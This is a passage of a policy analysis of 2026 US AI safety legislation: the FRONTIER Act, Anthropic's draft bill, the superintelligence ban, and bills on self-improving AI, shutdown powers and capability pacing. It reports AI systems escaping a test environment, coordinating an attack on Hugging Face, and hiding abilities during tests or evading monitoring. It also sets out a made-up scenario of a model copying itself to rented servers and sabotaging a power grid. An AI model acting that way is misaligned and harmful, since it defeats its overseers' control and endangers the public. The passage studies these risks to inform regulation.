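A start-up with billions from investors but no sales would not need a framework, just as under SB 53. But it would need one once it had earned $50 million over three years, whereas SB 53 requires one only after it earns more than $500 million in a single year.

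The compute threshold is a bigger weakness. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below it, so the bill could miss some of the strongest models on the market. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would run the system and could raise the threshold but not lower it, so adding those models would require another act of Congress.

The bill restored the words "single incident" to the definition of catastrophic risk and added cyber weapons to the kinds of weapon a model might help someone build. Loss of control is still reportable and still undefined, but developers would have 72 hours instead of 15 days to report it. An escape like the one from OpenAI's test environment would probably count, even if it hurt nobody.

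The June draft required a company's framework to deal with the risk that a model circumvents oversight while the company uses it internally. The July bill drops this requirement, although the verification organisations must still examine how very large developers use their models internally.

Those organisations would apply an unusual standard. Mitigation is "acceptable" if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. The bill prescribes no formula, but an auditor could reasonably multiply the two. Suppose the auditor expects a model to bring $50 billion in benefits and sees a 2% chance that it will cause $1 trillion of damage:

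0.02 × $1 trillion = $20 billion

The benefits are larger, so the model could pass despite a 1 in 50 chance of disaster. An auditor who thought human extinction was possible would have no agreed figure to replace the trillion. The under secretary could settle some of this in the rules for assessments.

The verification organisation would report to the company and the under secretary at the same time, at least every six months. The company would then have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do about any problems. The bill itself does not require the company to follow the organisation's recommendations, though later regulations could. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this system of private verifiers, welcomed the bill but asked for ways to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

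The bill also gives the new office no money beyond developers' registration fees. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, which now gets $15 million, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

### The power to suspend a model

S. 5616, the 2024 Senate bill, would have let officials block a model's release over weapons and cyber risks. The FRONTIER Act goes further and would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of any model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, including through loss of control.

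The secretary would start with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination and lasts up to 45 days. A final order needs a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it with a new finding each time. An order would also cover fine-tuned versions of the model and any later model the company trained substantially on its outputs. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke one could go to prison for up to 10 years.

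A company would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary could skip this if there was no time. Courts could hear constitutional objections at any stage but could not otherwise review a provisional order until a final order replaced it. The federal district court in Washington could then overturn the final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful.

No other federal official, not even the president, could restrict a developer's model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This clause makes sense given that in June the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from everyone. Bullock (2026), a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI think tank, objects in *Congress Should Do Something* that officials had to improvise with powers designed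 for other purposes and gave Anthropic no due process.

The secretary's power depends on the definition of catastrophic risk, so it has the same gaps as SB 53. The secretary could not act against a slow gain of influence or runaway AI research until a specific disaster was impending. Even then, the bill would not require the secretary to act.

### The dispute over state laws

Obernolte wanted a single national rule. In 2025 he supported a proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate removed from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. He then spent months looking for a Democrat to support a new attempt, Bullock writes. Trahan had favoured stricter oversight, and the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model persuaded her to take part. She accepted preemption of state laws, and he accepted federal duties for AI companies.

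The June draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, and the federal duties would have expired when the block ended. Trahan's office expected the clause to affect few laws. The office listed the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, which the draft would have turned into federal rules, along with a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarks.

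Bullock expected courts to interpret the clause more broadly. He cited *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on certain meat sales because it in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law did not let states do. By the same reasoning, courts might strike down a state law on chatbots for children if companies could comply only by training their models differently.

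He considered the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good. Its freeze would have stopped states from passing stronger laws from 2027 through 2029, when he expects the risks to be greater and harder to deny. States also pass AI safety laws far more easily than Congress does, so a mediocre federal law could stay in place for a long time.

A group of 203 state legislators from 42 states wrote on June 16 to oppose the freeze, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) reports that the co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

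Supporters of preemption worry about conflicting rules. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supported the draft and co-sponsored the July bill, warned that "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" could make the United States fall behind China (MeriTalk, *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*). Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argues that inconsistent rules cost small businesses most and could drive some services out of certain states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His association estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure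 rests on the group's own assumptions.

These arguments are weaker for rules on catastrophic risk than for AI rules in general. The three state laws already define such risks the same way, and few small businesses can afford to train a model large enough to fall under them.

A better argument for federal rules is that states lack the staff and expertise to enforce their own rules well. Illinois's auditors will compete for fees from the companies they inspect, and Bullock expects this to reward the least demanding auditors. He adds that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its safety practices only in general terms. The Commerce Department could set minimum standards for both audits and frameworks, but Congress could give it that power without overriding any state law.

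The July bill narrowed preemption to outside audits, incident reports and disclosure about catastrophic risks. States could still regulate how people use AI and protect children from it. Bullock was now much more enthusiastic. In *What They're Saying*, a collection of reactions to the bill published by Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, he calls it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he still wanted changes.

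The July bill's preemption never expires. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected even to a three-year freeze because "Three years is a lifetime in AI". Preemption would also start as soon as the bill became law, but developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks, so California could lose its own rules months before anything replaced them. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise praised the bill, asked Congress to close this gap. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* adds that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The June draft would have protected employees who reported breaches of federal AI law.

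On November 19 Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would set minimum federal rules. States could keep laws that protect people more than the federal act does, but the act would override weaker ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It may not always be obvious which law is stronger. For example, a state might require incident reports within 24 hours but cover fewer kinds of incident.

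Trahan had not released the full text by November 29, so details such as the compute threshold and the definition of catastrophic risk could still change. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the revised bill as keeping the independent verifiers and a power to block dangerous models, but lacking binding federal safety standards. Trahan has met the main objection to the earlier versions, but for now she has lost her Republican partner, Obernolte. He is not formally on the bill, though she says they are still talking. Democrats will control the House from January, but the bill would still need Republican votes in the Senate and the president's signature.

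### Anthropic's draft

On October 16 Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a draft bill in Congress, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The draft would let the government block a model's release or use over a foreseeable and imminent risk that passes SB 53's thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's controls, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The FRONTIER Act's list also includes chemical and nuclear weapons and crimes such as theft and extortion.

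Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each company and its frontier models. Companies could pay them, provided the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment. The department would have to ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington to halt the model, and no other agency could suspend it.

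Anthropic's spokesperson defended the draft, saying it would give the government the "ability to block or deter dangerous deployments of the most powerful models". The draft would also require developers to test their models, publish the findings and run a robust security programme. A judge would be a check on officials who acted on weak evidence or for political reasons. Anthropic has particular reason to want that check, because the Pentagon banned the company in February and the government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

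Bullock called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier labs had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The proposal would also override some state laws, including California's. In June Anthropic had written that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law". The House already has a stronger bill, which makes it harder to accept that Anthropic's draft is such a law. Press accounts of the draft also don't mention limits on the pace of AI development, which Amodei had publicly called for a month earlier.

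### An invented emergency under both texts

Suppose engineers at one of the largest AI companies discover that an unreleased model has copied itself to rented servers and planted malicious code in a power grid's control systems. Nobody has been hurt yet, but a winter blackout could kill hundreds of people.

Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, the company must tell a law enforcement agency by 9 a.m. on Tuesday because lives are in imminent danger. It has until 9 a.m. on Thursday to report the loss of control to the under secretary. The bill does not require that agency to alert the Commerce Department sooner. If the company's verification organisation also finds out, it has 72 hours from concluding that a catastrophe is imminent to refer the matter to the secretary.

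The secretary can issue a provisional order on the day they find out, with a written explanation of why there was no time to warn the company. The company must obey as soon as it receives the order. It has 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request.

Press accounts of Anthropic's draft describe a reporting deadline for evaluators but none for the company. Suppose the company discovers a risk on Monday and calls in its evaluator that day, and the evaluator completes the assessment at 9 a.m. on Friday. The Commerce Department might not hear until the same time the following Monday, a week after the discovery. Its lawyers must then persuade a judge that the risk is foreseeable, imminent and large enough. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours in urgent cases, so the hearing might take less time than the assessment did. If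 so, requiring companies to report emergencies immediately would speed up the response more than removing the court hearing would.

Neither order would by itself shut down the copies on the rented servers. The FRONTIER Act's orders bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts with them. An order could stop the developer from running or training the model, but investigators would still have to find the copies and get the servers' owners to shut them down.

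### The Senate talks on a duty of care

In September CNA reported that senators were discussing a different approach, a "duty of care" that would require developers of the most advanced models to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The talks included John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the negotiations.

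A duty of care sets an aim and lets each company decide how to meet it, so Congress would not have to choose test methods that soon go out of date. But a company may not learn whether its precautions were sufficient until a court considers them, possibly after a disaster.

The negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, and companies to be able to challenge those decisions in federal court. They had not settled how strong the power to block models should be. Part of the measure would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design nuclear or biological weapons. Cruz said the aim was to address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", which leaves out loss of control. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to test their models.

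The talks do not seem to have produced a bill. On December 4 Hashim and colleagues counted three serious bills on frontier AI: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. None of them came from these negotiators.

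## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would make it a crime to build superintelligence, and would pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. It goes further than the FRONTIER Act, which would let officials suspend a model once a catastrophe is imminent. Its sponsors are Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. The bill would also ban AI abilities that could lead to superintelligence. Today's best models arguably have some of these already, so the bill may forbid much more than its title suggests.

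The sponsors announced the bill and published a short summary on September 3, then unveiled the full bill on September 23, hours before Amodei and Altman addressed the UN Security Council. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) dates the bill's introduction to September 3, but the press release, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, calls it "forthcoming legislation". The bill had no number when it was unveiled, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), but it is now S. 5493.

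### The ban, the pause and the new department

The act's ban on superintelligence is permanent. Its temporary pause applies to systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, according to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026). The EU uses the same threshold. The pause would cover a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, but the FRONTIER Act would not.

The pause would start at once and end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, which could take a long time. The Department of Homeland Security opened within months of its founding law in 2002, but Congress assembled it largely from existing agencies. A president who disliked the new department could also prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, but might not enforce it.

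After the pause, a company would need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI. It would submit a plan before developing a system and get the department's approval before releasing it. Regulators would have full access to the company's systems, staff and facilities, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence.

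People who violated the act could go to prison for up to 20 years, twice the maximum in the FRONTIER Act. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve permanently. They might also have to hand over their technology for destruction. The sponsors compare these penalties to the existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

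The bill would also make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use tools such as export controls to keep other countries from building it. The American ban and pause would take effect even without such an agreement.

### Does the definition cover AGI?

The bill defines superintelligence by two tests, one of human performance and one of danger to humanity, and makes any system that meets either test illegal. The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, changed both tests between their September 3 summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, and their press release on the full bill, which Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reproduces.

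| | Summary of September 3 | Sponsors' description of September 23 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ability compared with people | Matches or exceeds | Exceeds |
| Range of abilities | "A broad range of domains or tasks" | "Most domains" |
| Systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level | Covered | Not mentioned |
| Danger to humanity | Could disempower humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government | Could destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government |

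The September 3 version of the human-performance test was close to a definition of AGI. A system that matched people across a broad range of tasks would have been illegal, even if it did not surpass them at any. Under the later version, a system meets the test only if it outperforms people, which sets the threshold above AGI. The threshold is still below what most researchers call superintelligence, because a system slightly better than people in most domains would meet it.

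The danger test also became harder to meet. A system that spread convincing lies about an election could arguably undermine the government but would not overthrow it.

Unlike the Hawley-Blumenthal definition, neither test depends on whether the system might escape human control. Sanders and Casar would ban even a perfectly obedient system if it outperformed people in most domains. This makes sense if the worry includes who gives the system its orders, and Casar warned about superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans".

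The change from "match" to "exceed" matters less than it seems, because the bill would also ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying any system that displays even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of this term as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, followed by six examples. The first is a system's capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include hacking, helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving people and modifying its own functions.

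An AGI would almost certainly have the first of these characteristics. If it matched people at most cognitive tasks, it could probably do the work of an AI researcher, and its owner could run thousands of copies at once. The bill therefore comes close to banning AGI without using the term, even though its definition of superintelligence no longer covers a system that only matches people.

### What a prosecutor would have to prove

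If the bill became law and a prosecutor charged the head of a company with building and operating one of the strongest models of late 2026, the prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the model fell under one of the bans. The Constitution forbids punishing work done before the law took effect, but the company would still possess the model afterwards.

The human-performance test would produce a long argument between experts. The model beats most people at programming, mathematics and many kinds of office work, but the prosecutor would first have to establish whether "human" means a typical adult or the best specialist in each field. The result would also depend on how the court divided up human abilities. If the prosecution listed ten domains and the model was ahead in seven, it would exceed people in most of them. The defence could split each of the three remaining domains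 into three narrower ones:

7 ÷ (7 + 9) = 7 ÷ 16, or about 44%

The same model would then be ahead in fewer than half. Courts usually resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour, and they can strike down a law too vague for people to know what it forbids.

A charge under the danger test would be even harder to prove, because the prosecutor would need evidence of an ability that no one has seen a model use and no one can safely test in full. The Hugging Face attack showed that AI agents could coordinate to break into companies, but people stopped them, and overthrowing the federal government would be much harder. Amodei's forecast that a swarm of agents might soon take over the internet would not prove that the defendant's model could do it now.

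The prosecutor would have a much better chance under the precursor ban. Reason accepts that it is debatable whether the speed-up METR measured at Anthropic counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but points out that the word "automate" has no such qualifier. The defence could reply that the models automate many research tasks while people still run the overall process. The defence would have more trouble with hacking, since several companies have admitted that their models broke into other organisations' systems.

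The prosecutor would also have to prove the defendant's state of mind. Reason reports that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a substantial risk, so an executive who had read test reports about the model's hacking skills could not easily claim ignorance. The company's own safety reports might be the most useful evidence, which could make companies reluctant to test their models thoroughly or record the results unless the department required them to.

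### The case for a ban

Supporters think the danger is too great to wait until a particular model poses an imminent threat. Sanders compared the situation to racing towards a cliff, where the driver should brake, not just ease off the gas. If a superintelligent system escaped human control, a court order or a fine might come too late.

Some people who build AI support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed it because superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path. Their support is good evidence that the fear is sincere, since the bill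 would stop much of their employers' work, but it doesn't show how common this view is inside the companies.

Altman does not support the ban, but his view of the risk helps the case for it. On the day Sanders and Casar unveiled the bill, he told the Security Council that a chance of catastrophe anywhere from 0.1% to 12% was not "remotely acceptable". If the catastrophe killed everyone on Earth, a 0.1% risk would amount to about eight million expected deaths. No regulator would license a power station or a drug with that risk. Altman concluded that companies should be ready to slow down and governments should agree on standards, while Sanders and Casar concluded that nobody should build superintelligence.

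The sponsors also distrust voluntary restraint. In a September 3 press release, they list promises by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to halt or delay development if their safeguards proved inadequate, and accuse all three of doing nothing meaningful to keep them. Anthropic announced a training delay in November, which makes the accusation less fair to it, but a legal pause would bind every American developer at the same time.

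### Objections and replies

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, opposes a permanent, unilateral ban as too broad in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), written on the day of the announcement. He also calls the proposal naive about how hard it is to measure what AI can do, and fears that authoritarians could "play games with the rules". He does see arguments for a temporary pause, and he told the US Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency.

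It is reasonable to fear that an administration could declare a disfavoured company's model superintelligent and approve a similar one from a company it favours. A court would have little to check that decision against if the law did not specify which people, tasks and tests to use.

Casar answered worries about lost benefits by saying, "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT." He added that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. Narrow medical tools might well fall outside the ban. It is less clear that ChatGPT would, because the sponsors say in their press release that current AI models can hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI", and the bill lists both abilities as grounds for a ban. The bill's use of the word "possess" could also make a university a criminal for downloading such a model to study its dangers.

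The sponsors could fix part of this problem by making the bill's text match their explanations. Casar described the target as AI that develops new AI "instead of humans", and Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that he wants to stop models from building better versions of themselves without human input. A ban on only that would leave most current research assistance legal. It would also start to apply much later, possibly after people could no longer follow what the models were doing.

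The most common objection is that China would continue developing superintelligence. Marcus thinks a unilateral ban would certainly leave the United States behind, and President Trump told the UN that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Sanders replied that Ronald Reagan had negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev and that Trump could do the same with Xi Jinping. The comparison only partly supports his bill, since Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to give up missiles together, under mutual inspection, whereas the United States would impose its ban first. Casar acknowledged that some people in the industry objected to a mandatory pause without an international agreement.

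The strength of the China objection depends on whether the first country to build superintelligence could control it. If it could, a ban might give China a decisive advantage. If it could not, winning the race would be as bad as losing it, and the United States would be safer not building the system even if China did. But an American ban would not stop a Chinese system from escaping control.

The pause on training runs above 10^25 operations would be easier to enforce domestically than the ban on certain abilities. Such runs need a lot of specialised chips and electricity, which inspectors can look for. But a developer may not discover a forbidden ability until after training, and a model might hide it during tests. Dangerous models trained below the threshold would be subject only to the ban.

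Marcus prefers a conditional rule proposed by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. It would let developers build systems with greater combined intelligence, generality and autonomy only after showing an independent authority, with high assurance, that they can align and control those systems. The 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence was also conditional, but only another act of Congress could lift this bill's ban. Even Scholz described a ban as a good change "for the foreseeable future".

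The conditional rule seems better than a permanent ban. It would stop the same dangerous projects for as long as nobody knew how to control them. The developer would have to prove safety, so a prosecutor would not have to prove superintelligence. But a regulator under political or commercial pressure could accept poor evidence. A permanent ban gives officials less room to do that, which may be why people who expect extinction prefer it.

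### The bill's prospects

The bill has little chance of passing in this Republican-controlled Congress. Trump said his administration would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". He also ordered the government to call AI "super intelligence" in its documents, apparently unaware that the word already had a meaning. Federal documents may therefore soon use nearly the same term for ordinary chatbots as the bill uses for the systems it would ban.

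The sponsors wanted the bill to be a top priority if Democrats won both chambers in November. Democrats won the House, but a reintroduced version would face the same obstacles in the Senate and the White House as the FRONTIER Act. Some advocates of regulation also have reservations about the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

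There may be more support outside Congress. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Sanders has already allied with Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, against data centres. In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against only recursive self-improvement, which he thought might attract some Republicans.

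## Bills on self-improving AI: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and others

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw AI that automates AI research, among many other things. Other members of Congress have written narrower measures on recursive self-improvement. The mildest would only collect data about it. The most detailed, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would let a federal agency limit how fast a company's AI improves. Representative Ro Khanna wants to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist.

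### Collecting data

George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, announced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act on August 29, 2026. According to MeriTalk, it would direct CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, to track how well AI systems can do AI research on their own. Federal pre-release tests of frontier models would have to measure this ability directly. Evaluators could also ask developers for internal figures, such as an estimate of how much work AI had completed without human review, and how they calculated it.

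Developers could refuse to take part in these tests, which are voluntary. Harrigan's office stressed that the bill would create no new mandates, so it only orders study or testing.

Whitesides argued that Washington is "essentially flying blind" on how fast people are automating AI research. Even voluntary figures would help. Anthropic already publishes some, and estimates in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Another company might count differently, so CAISI would need to see the methods. But a company with an alarming figure would have good reason not to join a voluntary programme.

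### A shutdown power

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, deals with systems that have already gone wrong. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

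Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days to write the rules. Companies would report incidents within 15 days, and the department could then order a slowdown or shutdown, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day, twice the maximum under the FRONTIER Act.

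Such an order could in principle interrupt runaway self-improvement, but the bill would probably not cover the systems involved. It covers a system only if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million and an operator offering it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A new model would not meet the revenue requirement unless officials treated every version of a product such as ChatGPT as one system. A model that a company uses only to build its successor would not meet it either, because it has no customers.

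The bill also excludes incidents during red-teaming or other structured testing. It therefore might not have covered the attack that prompted it, which began during a test and involved an unreleased model.

### Approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on December 3 as part of an AI safety package, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing system, in which developers would need federal approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would evaluate the models, and a new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee the system.

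Schiff had explained his reasons in September in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). He wondered whether Congress was asleep as the country hurtled "towards AGI and the unknown", and he called for independent monitors inside AI companies and a law requiring companies to pace new developments safely.

Requiring a licence to release a model does little to control how fast AI improves. A company could keep its best model in house, use it to design the next one, and ask for approval only when it wanted to release one. By then its models might be several generations ahead of any the regulator had seen.

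### The SAFE AI Act

The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act would check models earlier. Its sponsors are Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah. They published an outline on November 19 and a discussion draft on December 2, according to Targeted News Service.

Under the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Companies would face civil penalties for violations, and states could pass stronger laws (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

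Anthropic and OpenAI have already promised to admit outside evaluators. But Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the evaluators are getting less than the employee-like access they were promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. Companies would find it harder to limit access if a statute guaranteed it.

The most novel part of the draft concerns the pace of AI development. CAISI could require each company to set limits on its own progress and then "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". The limits could also apply to the resources a company uses to build its frontier models. CAISI could also require companies to maintain "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research, and they call this the first bill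 to address self-improvement and pacing directly. The Sanders-Casar bill addressed self-improvement earlier, but with a ban instead of an adjustable limit.

A company might let AI agents propose changes to the next model, run the experiments and start the training run, while its staff read a weekly summary. Under the clause, CAISI could require a qualified employee to review the evidence and approve each major training run. The agents could still do most of the work, but they could not move to the next generation without a person's approval, and progress would be no faster than the reviews. If the reviewers began approving everything within seconds, CAISI could limit capabilities or computing power instead.

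CAISI would not have to use any of these powers, and a president who opposed limits could stop it from using them. In the clause as Hashim and colleagues quote it, the companies also specify the bounds. The effect of these bounds would therefore depend heavily on whether CAISI could reject one that was too generous.

The draft would also hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Under ordinary negligence law, a victim like Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI had been careless. If the draft's rule applies regardless of fault, the victim would only have to show that OpenAI's agents did the damage. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei prefers the ordinary rule, saying companies should pay when they fail to take reasonable care. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful with their test environments, but it is a weak protection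 against a catastrophe that would cost more than any company could pay.

### How to measure the growth of capabilities

A limit on growth needs a number that CAISI can check. The obvious candidate is a score that combines many benchmarks, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Suppose CAISI allowed a company 12 points a year on an index of this kind. The company's model scores 150 on January 1, and its successor scores 158 on July 1:

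8 ÷ 0.5 = 16 points a year

The company seems to have broken the limit. But it could reply that it finished the older model three months before CAISI tested it, so the gain took nine months:

8 ÷ 0.75 = 10.7 points a year

Measurement error could matter even more. If each score could be off by 2 points either way, the true gain could be from 4 to 12 points, or 8 to 24 points a year using CAISI's dates. The company could also dispute the choice of tests, the tools and computing time the model had, and whether a point near the top of the scale means as much as one lower down. CAISI could settle many of these questions in advance by fixing the dates, tests and margin of error. It would have more trouble with a company that did not bring out a model's full abilities until after the test.

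Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different measure in November, based on pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts. Companies would agree on a level of loss and not train a model to a lower loss until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. The measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to do things like write code and solve science problems.

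That is also its main weakness, according to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable without changing its pretraining loss. IT之家 gives his figures for four OpenAI models, with capability scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
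| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was much more capable. Kaplan also thinks companies could game the measure or rely even more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed tasks can teach a model to chase scores. He would combine capability scores with tests of whether models can evade monitoring, data on how much AI speeds up research, and auditors inside the companies.

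Limiting the computing power used to improve models would avoid the need to score the models themselves. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest that companies disclose how they divide up their computing power and use no more than 15% of it to make models more capable, with independent auditors verifying the figures. They estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", meaning runaway self-improvement, by about a year.

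Chips are easier to count than abilities, but companies would argue about what each chip was doing. For example, an experiment that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could pass as safety research or as product development. Dean and Larsen concede in their supplements to the proposal that the basic auditing method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but they think extra measures could keep the error to about 6%.

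Better algorithms also get more out of the same chips. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms. He thinks progress could speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't get much bigger. Since June, Anthropic has recommended that rules for large developers start at 10^25 operations instead of 10^26.

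A waiting period requires the least measurement. Amodei has suggested that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). CAISI would need to know when the company finished the model and how the company then used it. Developers update their models constantly, so they could still dispute what counts as a new model.

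CAISI would probably do best to start with waiting periods and human approval, which it can verify from a company's records. It would probably do best to use capability scores as a warning sign, because a fine that depended on a difference of two or three index points would be hard to defend in court.

### The 18-month wait

Hashim and colleagues think timing is the draft's biggest problem. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. If the bill became law on July 1, 2027, they would start on January 1, 2029.

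A lot could happen in the meantime. If Anthropic's models kept up the faster pace that METR measured, about 1.9 times the old one, 18 months would bring as much progress as the old pace did in almost three years:

18 × 1.9 = 34 months

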